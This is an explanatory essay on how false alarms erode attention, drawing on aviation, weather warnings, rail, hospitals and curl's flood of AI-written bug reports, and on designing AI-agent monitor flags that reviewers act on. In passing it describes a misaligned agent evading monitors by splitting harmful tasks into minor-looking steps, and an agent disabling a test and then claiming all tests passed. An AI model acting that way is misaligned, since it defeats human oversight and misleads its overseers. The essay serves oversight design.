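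When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less with its warnings. Programmers likewise tended to reject the bug reports they found hardest to understand. A reviewer of AI agents may also reject flags about subtle problems, which could include the ones she most needs help to notice.

In West African airspace, conflict alerts were about as imprecise as the monitor in the million-session example. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li) examined 315 alerts from January to November 2023. Experts judged 313 of them false, a precision of 0.6%. In most cases, the software had received two position readings for one plane and treated them as two planes about to collide. Most of the rest occurred because controllers habitually closed a plane's flight record shortly before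 the plane left their airspace.

Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Even at this precision, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many. But people may exaggerate their diligence in a survey, and two true alerts are too few to show how controllers would respond to a real conflict. The alerts also came only about once a day, so checking each one took little time, though 19 of the 26 still said false alerts added to their workload.

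None of the alerts led to an incident. Controllers had other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier, which may explain why ignoring this one did no visible harm. Reviewers at a company with several monitors might also be able to ignore one without harm, but only if the others catch the same problems.

### Hurricanes and tornadoes

Members of the public resemble AI reviewers less than air traffic controllers do, but forecasters' records let researchers compare places that had many false warnings with places that had few. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues reported that 74% of US tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false, meaning no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. They also reviewed earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, much of which had found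 no cry-wolf effect. Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of hurricanes, for example, found that false alarms did not significantly affect whether people later evacuated.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

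Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning time (how far ahead the warning came) had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the US National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If people who review AI warnings respond the same way, a designer who sets a monitor to flag more cases could lose as much through ignored flags as she gains by catching more problems. However, the study didn't measure how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

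Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing responses. They asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done after it. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take any protective action, and to shelter in particular. If the researchers entered the ratio in percentage points, as the size of their estimates suggests, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower for each ten-point increase.

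People did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. The actual ratio did not reliably predict these ratings, and the ratings did not predict who took action. People may have learned from experience without being able to report what they had learned, or the counties may have differed in some way that the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their result.

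Two other surveys add to the disagreement. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people in the south-eastern United States took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

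These studies make a cry-wolf effect plausible for tornado warnings but don't establish how large it is. They also give a reason not to predict reviewers' behaviour from interviews alone. Students in the chemical-plant experiment could judge their alarm's precision fairly well, but only after feedback on every mistake, whereas nobody routinely tells the public which tornado warnings were false.

### The Washington Metro collision

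On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collision to a fault in one of the roughly 3,000 electrical circuits that detected trains on the track.

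According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it after a crew replaced part of it on 17 June. When a train stopped on that section of track, the control system treated it as empty and commanded the next train to accelerate to 55 mph.

Software in the control room raised an alarm when a circuit appeared to detect a nonexistent train or lose track of a real one. Controllers received about 5,000 alarms a week for phantom trains and 3,000 for lost ones, or one alarm every 76 seconds across the network. About 100 circuits accounted for most of the alarms. The circuit near Fort Totten would have set off alarms throughout the five days before the collision. The NTSB wrote that the number of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" controllers, and concluded that nobody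 could have expected them to see the collision coming.

This is an inference from the number of alarms, since the NTSB had no measurements of how controllers responded to them. Other features of the system could have had the same result. The railway classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted any that a controller had not acknowledged within 60 seconds. The symbol for the faulty circuit also returned to normal whenever the circuit seemed to recover. And the NTSB could not establish what controllers were supposed to do about an alarm, so even a controller who believed every alarm might have done nothing.

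Many of the alarms may also have been accurate. A circuit that flickers between "occupied" and "empty" is faulty, so the alarms resembled the benign triggers that security analysts complain about. Even without the inaccurate alarms, controllers would still have had the harder task of telling a nuisance from a fault that could hide a train.

The crew that replaced the part had also reported the faulty circuit directly. They told the maintenance centre on 17 June that it was flickering, and staff opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. Managers reviewed a list of incidents, but this fault wasn't on it because staff had not recorded it as an incident. In the same five days, maintenance workers completed nine other repair orders, and jobs that affected train movements took priority. Distrust of noisy alarms can't explain why a report from the railway's own crew went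 unanswered.

A precise monitor is little use if nobody has the job of reading its output. After a similar fault almost caused two collisions in 2005, the railway's engineers built a better detector, a program that searched past records for circuits that had stopped detecting a train. They recommended running it once a month. Some managers said they ran it weekly, but a superintendent found no records to confirm this.

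The collision is therefore a poor test of the cry-wolf effect, but it shows how a true warning can fail to reach anyone who will act on it. To avoid this, a company should specify who must respond to each kind of flag, how, and how quickly. It should also keep each flag open until someone has decided what to do about it.

### Public health, security and hospitals

In public health, reviewers rejected an entire source of statistical warnings. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) describe their work at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group whose three reviewers search up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. The group tried alerting them whenever a figure strayed too far from its recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day.

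The reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They then missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether a batch of uninteresting alerts meant a quiet day or a badly set threshold. A reviewer of AI agents faces the same uncertainty after forty false flags.

Distrust was probably only part of the reason the reviewers abandoned the alerts. Checking 30,000 alerts a day at five seconds each would have taken three reviewers about 14 hours apiece. Nobody required them to use the system for any set time, so they could stop once it no longer seemed worthwhile. They still needed to search the data, and they replaced a systematic search with one that favoured places already in the news.

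Joshi and colleagues replaced the alerts with a ranked list that put the most unusual data first. Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had before. But the comparison was with manual browsing, and the new system also had better maps, charts and filters, so the ranking may explain only part of the gain. The trial also doesn't show that the reviewers would have returned to the old alerts if there had been fewer of them.

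Computer security has a longer history of complaints about false alerts, but much of the evidence is analysts' accounts of their own work. In 2022 Alahmadi and colleagues reported that analysts felt a steady stream of false positives made their decisions worse. Ndichu and colleagues write that, besides switching off whole classes of alerts, analysts cope by skimming the queue by severity or relying too heavily on the severity score a tool assigns. Few of the 87 main studies in their survey tested a system in real operations, so it is unclear how well most of the proposed remedies work on a busy shift.

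Skimming alerts by severity is more selective than ignoring a whole source, because the analyst still uses some of the information in each alert. But it depends on accurate severity scores. Ndichu and colleagues warn that capable attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A misaligned AI agent might do the same if it learned which kinds of flags reviewers skip, for example by breaking a harmful task into steps that each look minor. Tornadoes and faulty track circuits don't adapt to what people ignore, so evidence from those settings may understate the danger of ignoring warnings in a predictable way.

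Hospitals have very high rates of unhelpful alarms. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites estimates that 74–99% of alarms from patient monitors require no action, and that clinicians override more than 90% of computerised advice in some settings. These override rates don't show that clinicians miss real problems. If 5 alerts in 100 matter and a doctor overrides 92, she may have acted on all five important ones and three others, or she may have overridden all five.

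Misro and colleagues also write that clinicians respond more slowly to real events when many alerts are unhelpful. That would be direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect, but they cite earlier research for it and don't say how large the delay is.

One proposal is to use software to remove false alarms before clinicians see them. In a simulation, the software suppressed 82 of 98 invented false alarms. The published results cover only false alarms, so a filter that suppressed everything would have scored 98 out of 98. A test of a filter for an AI monitor's flags would be just as uninformative if it left out true flags.

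Statistical alerts can be more precise than bedside alarms. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes software that flagged unusual treatment decisions in the records of heart-surgery patients. Experts reviewed 222 of its alerts and judged 25–66% of them worth raising, and the share was highest for the most unusual decisions. The experts were assessing past cases for a study, so their verdicts don't show whether busy doctors would have responded.

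Hauskrecht and colleagues also note that hospitals often switch off rules that produce too many false alerts, and that staff may ignore the rules that remain. Switching off a rule is safer than ignoring it, provided someone records the decision, because the hospital then knows it has lost that protection and can look for a replacement. If staff quietly ignore a rule, the hospital may still count it as a safeguard.

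### Why the findings differ

The air traffic controllers that Wickens and colleagues studied could see a conflict developing on their own displays. The alert was a backup, so it could be wrong half the time without doing much harm. Reviewers of AI agents don't watch thousands of sessions as they happen, so a reviewer who dismisses a true flag without reading it will probably have no other reason to look at that session.

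People who have other evidence can also show distrust by checking a warning before they act on it. Nautilus quotes a resident of Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake. She said she would now wait and try to find out whether the siren was real before leaving. She still pays attention to it, but the delay could kill her in a real emergency. A reviewer who reads transcripts of finished work loses little by checking first, but even a short delay may be too long if a monitor is meant to stop an agent before it deletes a database.

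The consequences of ignoring a true warning also differ. A controller who ignores a true conflict alert may see two planes collide within minutes, with little doubt about who was responsible. A reviewer who ignores a true flag about an AI agent may see no harm for months, and the harm will probably fall on someone else. This is a reason to expect AI reviewers to ignore more warnings than controllers do. But some people ignore tornado warnings even though they are risking their own lives, so high personal stakes don't always prevent neglect.

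Some false alarms are also easier to forgive than others. A tornado warning can be false even though the storm was dangerous, and many of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed distinguished between justified and unjustified false alarms. This could explain why false weather warnings sometimes do little damage. But the researchers found no reliable link between how people defined a false alarm and whether they took action, so this explanation is unproven.

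AI monitors can raise both reasonable and silly false flags. An agent that copies a password into a new file may turn out to have permission, but a careful reviewer would still want to know about it. A company could record such flags separately from silly ones, which probably reduce people's trust in the monitor more.

Finally, researchers chose their cases in different ways. The NTSB investigated the Metro alarms because a collision had happened. Even if controllers across the country ignored such alarms, investigators would write about it only where trains crashed, so their reports could not show how much ignoring the alarms raised the risk. Wickens and colleagues studied alerts from ordinary operations. Their sample gives a fairer picture of everyday behaviour, but it is too small to rule out a rare lapse that could cause a disaster. Joshi and colleagues wrote about a failed system that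 they had replaced, and teams whose alerts work adequately have less reason to publish.

### How AI reviewers compare

Reviewers of AI flags can check a warning before acting on it, which is also the most important advantage air traffic controllers have. But they share some of the public health reviewers' disadvantages. Their checks are optional unless someone requires them, they can't easily tell a quiet period from a badly set threshold, and they may face far more flags than they can read.

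The number of flags varies a lot between companies and between stages of review. Anthropic's monitors raise more than ten times as many flags a week as the Washington Metro's track circuits raised alarms, but people read only about 50 of them, which takes about 12 hours a week at fifteen minutes each. A smaller company that sends a monitor's raw output to its engineers would be in a position more like Delphi's, or like that of open-source maintainers who receive large numbers of AI-written security reports.

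The field evidence doesn't establish a precision below which reviewers stop responding. Most of the West African controllers said they still analysed alerts at a precision of 0.6%, when they received about one a day and could check it against other information. Delphi's reviewers gave up when tens of thousands came each day. For an AI monitor, the number of flags per reviewer and the time needed to check each one may predict neglect at least as well as precision does. Before launch, a deployer can multiply the expected number of flags by the expected time per check and compare the total with the hours reviewers will have.

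## What happened with AI-written security reports

From about 2024, the people who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, received large numbers of security warnings written by AI. Strangers asked language models to find flaws in well-known programs and forwarded the answers, often without checking them. Most of these reports were wrong, and some maintainers began to judge reports by whether they looked AI-written.

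The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has described the reports and his reactions to them on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. During 2025, fewer than 1 in 20 reports identified a real vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). His team complained loudly but kept reading the reports, so it noticed when they improved.

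### From one real report in six to one in twenty

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, through the website HackerOne. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, gives the rewards as $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time Stenberg first complained about AI in early 2024, curl had received 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining two thirds had caused little trouble, because bad reports were usually easy to spot.

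AI made false reports harder to spot. One report from December 2023 was detailed and well written, and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times, then questioned the sender for hours before deciding that the flaw didn't exist. In May 2025 another report described an attack on a function that curl does not contain, and included faked output from a debugging tool.

| Period | Share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities | Number of reports |
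|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Over 15% | Less than half the 2025 rate |
| 2025 | Below 5% | About two a week in the first half of the year |
| From March 2026 | 15–16% | About double the 2025 rate |

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report took up three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. If one report in twenty was real, the team spent 30 to 240 hours on reports for every vulnerability it confirmed. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take all of that time.

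Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-value AI output, and about 5% as genuine. The other three quarters did not describe real vulnerabilities either, though he often suspected that their senders had used AI and hidden it. Deleting all the recognisable slop unread, without losing any genuine reports, would have raised the share of genuine reports only from 5% to about 6%.

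### What curl tried

In May 2025 curl began asking people who submitted security reports whether they had used AI. Anyone who said yes could expect a series of follow-up questions. Brockmeier writes that the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI.

The team also banned people who sent slop, but banned users could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but new accounts avoid that penalty too. Stenberg tried public shaming, including by publishing a list of the worst reports. He thought it had some effect, but not enough.

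At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg said on 4 February that the change might not make much difference. The number of reports then fell substantially, though he wondered whether senders just hadn't found the new address. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying, and reports soon came in at about double the 2025 rate, so money had not been the only thing attracting reports.

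The reports were also much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the confirmed rate at 15–16% and said that almost every report now showed signs of AI use. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who would send anything for a chance of money. But better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal social media poll that they were seeing the same trend. A much larger study of bug reports also found that AI-involved reports became more accurate over time.

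### The AI findings that curl welcomed

During the flood, curl's maintainers were also fixing bugs that AI had found. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg says that curl received its first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report in August 2025, from a Google team. The next month Joshua Rogers, a researcher curl's maintainers had never dealt with, reported a real flaw in a little-used feature. Attackers couldn't have reached the flaw, but only because the feature was broken in another way. The maintainers removed the feature.

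Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg and a colleague worked through it in a few days and made about 50 fixes. Rogers later sent more lists, as did Stanislav Fort, whose company Aisle has its own AI tools. Stenberg (2025) reported in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that by mid-October the team had gone through all 809 items and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120.

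Stenberg praised these lists even though about 85% of their items led to no fix. Few of the items were complete mistakes. Many described minor issues that the team didn't think worth changing, and he found that even the items he rejected often contained some insight. The bounty reports, by contrast, tended to present invented flaws as critical. This fits the earlier suggestion that reasonable false flags damage trust less than silly ones, though the lists also came from people who wanted to help and weren't claiming a reward for each item.

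Stenberg concluded that "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI". Rogers had no history with the project, so the team's trust in him seems to have come from one accurate report and the quality of what followed. If curl had rejected everything found with AI that September, it would have missed about 120 fixes.

### A higher bar at Node.js

Matteo Collina helps handle security reports for Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. In *Triaging the AI Horde*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Adventures in Nodeland*, he says he receives 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. Many describe behaviour that Node.js does not treat as a security problem. He accepted too many false reports in the past and would now rather push back too hard than let another through.

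Collina examines reports with his own AI agent. He repeatedly challenges the agent's conclusions until it produces either a long explanation of why the report is wrong or, less often, an argument that convinces him the report is right. This is stricter than curl's approach, but he still investigates reports rather than dismissing them on sight. He doesn't say how many turn out to be true, so we can't tell whether his threshold is now too high.

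He also pays much more attention once he realises there is a person behind a report. That is a judgement about the sender, and it may be sensible, because a person can rerun a test or explain what they saw, and may have checked the claim before sending it. But the same habit would put an accurate automated tool, such as an AI safety monitor, at a disadvantage.

Other people's bad reports can also hurt good researchers. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher, who says that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He no longer expects to send his best work to some programs he has helped for a decade, because they don't distinguish him from people with no credibility. A monitor wouldn't stop reporting for that reason, but its true flags could face the same delay.

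### Whether maintainers have thrown away true reports

Some maintainers reject submissions because of who or what sent them. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that Matplotlib, a Python tool for drawing charts, turned down an AI agent's submission because the project did not accept any from agents. On a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2025), one maintainer said he had started ignoring "hallucinated nonsense" or closing it summarily. In a later case on Openwall (2026), a moderator advised readers to ignore four apparently AI-written reports from one sender, whose email address didn't exist, but published them in case anyone wanted to check.

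There appears to be no documented case of a maintainer dismissing a security report as AI-written and later learning that it was true. This is only slightly reassuring, because a maintainer who closes a report unread won't discover the mistake unless someone else finds the same flaw, and even then may not connect it to the closed report.

The closest evidence comes from *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and had people settle the disagreements. The study separated bugs that AI had discovered from bugs that a person had found and then diagnosed or described with AI's help. Maintainers took about two actions on an ordinary report, such as trying to reproduce the bug or suggesting a fix. Compared with ordinary reports from the same project and quarter, they took 0.93 fewer actions on each bug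 in the first group and 0.46 more on each bug in the second.

Fewer than 20% of the AI-discovered reports got a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Maintainers closed 160 of them within 90 days, 96 without a clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 had no comments. If a quarter of these 71 described real bugs, about 18 valid reports were closed without comment. But some of the 71 may have been closed because a developer fixed the bug without saying so, and others may have described flaws too theoretical to matter. Maintainers also confirmed a smaller share of AI-discovered reports than of comparable ones, by about 11 percentage points, but they did not reject a significantly larger share. About 62% of the AI-discovered reports had no clear verdict.

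Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered. They disclosed the use of AI, and people checked each finding and reran the test that triggered it before submission. Maintainers accepted 37 reports, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 14. Disclosing the use of AI evidently doesn't prevent a report from being accepted if the evidence is good, at least when a named person will answer questions about it.

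Maintainers' dismissal of AI-written work on sight is clearer in code contributions than in security reports. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 proposed code changes that maintainers had labelled slop. In 117 cases maintainers gave no reason except that the change looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave no reason at all. In 82 cases they cited the author's profile, such as a new account that had sent many proposals. Half of the rejected changes were closed within about six hours.

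Some of this work was useful. Maintainers merged 11 of the changes and replaced another 12 with new versions that reused some or all of the original. Only about 4% of authors protested, but the rest may not have agreed with the decisions, since someone who has an agent send out dozens of proposals may never read the replies. About 42% of the cases came from two projects, and a bad code change is different from a false warning, so the findings may not apply to other projects or to warnings. The study shows that experienced people will reject AI work on appearance alone, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong to do so.

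A report's style is a poor guide to whether the bug is real. Liu and colleagues found no significant link between using AI to write a report and whether it was valid, but reports whose senders had used AI to reproduce the bug had more than twice the odds of being valid. Stenberg told his audience that AI reports are too polite, too long and full of bullet points. In 2024 he pointed out that a fluent AI style may show only that someone wanted help with their English. He expected maintainers to start dismissing reports because of such signs and thought this would be unfortunate.

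### What a false flag cost curl in 2026

Even a good scanner can take up a lot of maintainers' time. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to search curl's code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Members of curl's security team spent several hours on them, as Stenberg recounts on daniel.haxx.se. They accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

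The word "confirmed" amused Stenberg because only the AI had confirmed anything. In Breznitz's shock experiments, a cancelled threat did more damage when it had seemed more likely, so a monitor that overstates its certainty may lose more trust with each error. But the Mythos report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Anyone who judged the model only by its most dramatic claims would have thought it was wrong four times out of five. Across all roughly 25 findings, precision was about 4% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, but could be as high as 88% if ordinary bugs count too.

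A later audit had a similar result. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, produced 22 findings, and curl treated one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's June newsletter (2026). The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

Still, Stenberg estimated on daniel.haxx.se in May that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. By his rough count, the project had published a dozen or more of the findings as vulnerabilities.

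True reports take time too. Curl was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and three times the share were real, so it was confirming about six times as many vulnerabilities. Each needed a fix and a public notice. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes working on reports almost all day and says his wife had become worried about his hours. The team then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he writes that he received one by email anyway and ignored it, but he doesn't say whether it was true. By then he considered the reports good, so the pause was due to overload, not distrust.

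### How far this applies to AI safety monitors

Curl's experience shows how quickly a source's reputation can become out of date. In February 2026 Stenberg told an audience that only one report in 20 or 30 was real, but from March about one in six was. A maintainer who had stopped reading reports in January would have missed the improvement and still believed the old figure. The curl team saw it because they kept opening reports even when only 5% were real. They may have been unusually motivated. Stenberg says that curl's security is personal to him, and his code runs on billions of devices. A reviewer who has inherited somebody else's monitor may give up much sooner.

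The figures for curl come almost entirely from Stenberg, who also decides with his team which reports count as vulnerabilities. The project publishes its closed reports, so outsiders can check many of those decisions. But curl is a single famous project, and its experience was unusual. According to HackerOne's figures, the number of reports curl received rose sharply during 2025, while the numbers for comparable projects that paid bounties, including Node.js, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly.

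Curl's security reports and an internal monitor's warnings differ most in who sends them. Curl's maintainers heard from a changing crowd of strangers, many of whom wanted money or credit and could return under a new name. An internal monitor gains nothing from a false flag and can't open a second account, so bans, shaming and ending payment for reports have no real equivalent. The company can instead correct the monitor and keep a complete record of how often each version was right.

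Curl's maintainers could also settle many disputes by running the code, whereas someone reviewing a monitor's flags may have to guess what an agent was trying to do. The maintainers worked with people like Rogers and Fort, who knew their tools and would discuss the findings. No one vouches for a monitor's flags unless the company gives an engineer that job.

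## Designing flags so that true ones are acted on

Curl's maintainers could often tell whether a report was true by running some code. A deployer can also make a monitor's flags easier to check and keep many of the false ones from reaching reviewers. Most of these measures require money or reviewers' time, and some cause the deployer to miss a few more real problems.

### Making flags quick to check

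In the chemical-plant experiment, students could not inspect the containers, and many of those with imprecise alarms ignored nearly every alarm. Manzey and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 80 new students, who could call up an image that always showed correctly whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which students couldn't order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check the alarms. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a precision of 0.1 or 0.3, none ignored 90% or more of them, and only two ignored more than half. At a precision of 0.1, students responded correctly to about 98% of alarms. But the three groups with the lowest precision completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 when they could not check.

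These students checked more than the scoring justified. They usually checked alarms at a precision of 0.1, where ignoring an alarm is right 90% of the time, but often skipped the check at a precision of 0.9, where acting on an alarm is right just as often. Manzey and colleagues suggest that missing a real fault may have felt worse than responding to a false alarm, although both lost the same number of points. Reviewers of AI agents may feel the same way, since for them a miss usually is worse.

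Two further experiments, with 60 students each, made checking less attractive. In one, a check involved two readings and took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the other, students had a third task, exchanging the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The group of 12 whose alarms had a precision of 0.1 ignored most of them, and three of its members ignored over 90%. At a precision of 0.3, checking was still the most common response.

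Competing work therefore mattered more than a longer check, but the increase was only six seconds. The length of checks can still matter to a deployer, because a fifteen-minute check is itself a heavy workload.

People may also check warnings less as they gain experience. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students an alarm for threats in drone photographs, which they could check by switching screens. The alarm was right 70% of the time it went off. Over 100 ten-second trials, the share of alarms that students acted on without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last. If most of a monitor's flags are false, reviewers might instead start dismissing them without checking, but the experiment did not test this.

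To be quick to check, a flag from a monitor of AI agents should contain the main evidence: the action the agent took, the transcript passage that gives the context, and the rule the agent may have broken. If an agent disabled a test, the flag could show the instruction to keep the test, the edit that disabled it, and the agent's later statement that every test passed. If this cut the average check from fifteen minutes to three, checking the 1,009 flags in the million-session example would take about 50 hours instead of 252.

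There is some evidence that labelling the excerpts matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) classifies the reasons language models gave for wrongly rejecting other models' correct work. When excerpts did not state which option they described, the reviewing models gave this as the reason for about 60% of the 592 wrongful rejections. With labels, there were 342 wrongful rejections, none for that reason. However, rejections that the researchers attributed to excessive scepticism rose from about 60 to 170, so labels removed one reason for rejecting correct work and partly exposed another. Human reviewers may respond differently.

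Less evidence supports having flags point to the rule at issue. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of online content moderation, argues that models can save moderators effort by highlighting the relevant clause of a policy. This seems likely to help a reviewer who would otherwise search a long policy, if the model picks the right clause.

A short excerpt can also mislead. If the monitor leaves out the message in which a user gave an agent permission to use a password, a harmless action will look like theft. It could also leave out the line that makes a harmless-looking action suspicious. Each excerpt should therefore link to its place in the full transcript, and reviewers should read the surrounding text before they close a flag about a serious problem.

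### Whether the monitor's explanation helps

A language model monitor can also explain in writing why it raised a flag. This helps reviewers only if they can tell explanations of true flags from explanations of false ones. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), researchers asked models why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic. The answers relied on general safety norms and seldom mentioned details of the people and things in the comment. A reviewer who read only such an answer would be unlikely to spot the mistake.

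An explanation could even do harm if it made every flag more convincing without helping reviewers tell true flags from false ones. Suppose reviewers escalate 50% of true flags and 10% of false ones without explanations, and 70% and 30% with them. In the million-session example, adding explanations would lead reviewers to escalate about two more real problems and 200 more harmless sessions.

A deployer can test whether explanations help by taking flags already known to be true or false and showing each one to some reviewers with its explanation and to others without it. The explanations help if reviewers who see them escalate more of the true flags without escalating many more of the false ones. Explanations are safer when they contain claims that a reviewer can verify in seconds, such as "the agent edited this line after the user told it not to". A reviewer can't check a general statement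 that the behaviour is "consistent with deception".

### Grading flags by likelihood

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that show how likely they are to be true. A red light might mean that a fault is almost certain, and a yellow light that it is only possible. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm designs with 44 students in the simulated chemical plant. The students could not check the containers, 30% of which were faulty. Each design raised 68 alarms per 100 containers, but one gave every alarm the same grade, while the others sorted them into two or three grades of likelihood.

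| Design | Grade | Alarms | Precision | Alarms students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Two grades | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three grades | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three grades | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades of alarm than with one, and fewer still with three. They improved mainly by acting on fewer false alarms. The number of faults they missed did not fall significantly, partly because some true alarms were given the low grade, yellow. With two grades, about 15 of the 29 true alarms were yellow, and students ignored three quarters of yellow alarms. With three grades, about six true alarms were yellow, and students ignored practically all of them.

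Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that students using the three-grade alarm treated yellow as no alarm. If so, an ungraded alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. A later experiment in the same simulated plant supported this idea. The strict alarm missed about seven of 30 faults, but its users responded every time it sounded, and they missed fewer faults in total than people with a looser alarm, graded or not. A designer who loosens a threshold to avoid misses can therefore end up with more misses once users' responses are counted. But the strict alarm had a precision of 69%, which a monitor for very rare problems is unlikely to reach by changing its threshold alone.

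When people can check alarms before acting on them, grading mainly saves time. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, students who could check did so for 92% of ungraded alarms. When alarms were graded yellow or red, they checked 92% of the yellow ones but only 37% of the red ones, and acted on the other red ones without checking. Their decisions about containers were no more accurate than with ungraded alarms, but they had more time for their other task. Reviewers of AI agents can also check, so a deployer should expect grades to save time and help reviewers decide what to review first, more than to improve their verdicts.

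Deployers need to make sure that low-grade flags aren't neglected. Suppose the monitor in the million-session example puts 50 flags in its high grade, of which 5 are true, and the other 959 in its low grade, of which 4 are true. Reviewers who read only the high grade would find 10% of those flags true and might be pleased with the monitor, but they would miss four of the nine problems it had caught. At $50 a check and $100,000 saved per problem, checking a low-grade flag still saves, on average, about eight times what it costs. A deployer who can't pay for all 959 checks should at least have reviewers read a random sample and record that the others went unread.

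A flag's grade should also be based only on how likely the flag is to be true. Severity levels such as OpenAI's describe how bad a problem would be, and a flag for a terrible problem may still be very unlikely to be true. In the eight sets of security alerts that Uetz and colleagues tested, ranking by severity alone put a random true alert above a random false one only 72% of the time, compared with 92% for their full method. A monitor's stated confidence is also unreliable until someone has compared it with reviewers' verdicts. If the monitor marks flags as "90% likely" and only 30% of them are true, reviewers will soon learn to distrust the label.

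### Filtering flags before people see them

A filter, unlike a grade, removes some flags from the queue. Suppose the company in the million-session example adds a second automated check that passes 90% of true flags and 2% of false ones. Of the original 1,009 flags, about 8 true and 20 false ones reach reviewers, a precision of about 29%. Reading them takes 7 hours instead of 252, but the company now misses about two of the ten real problems instead of one.

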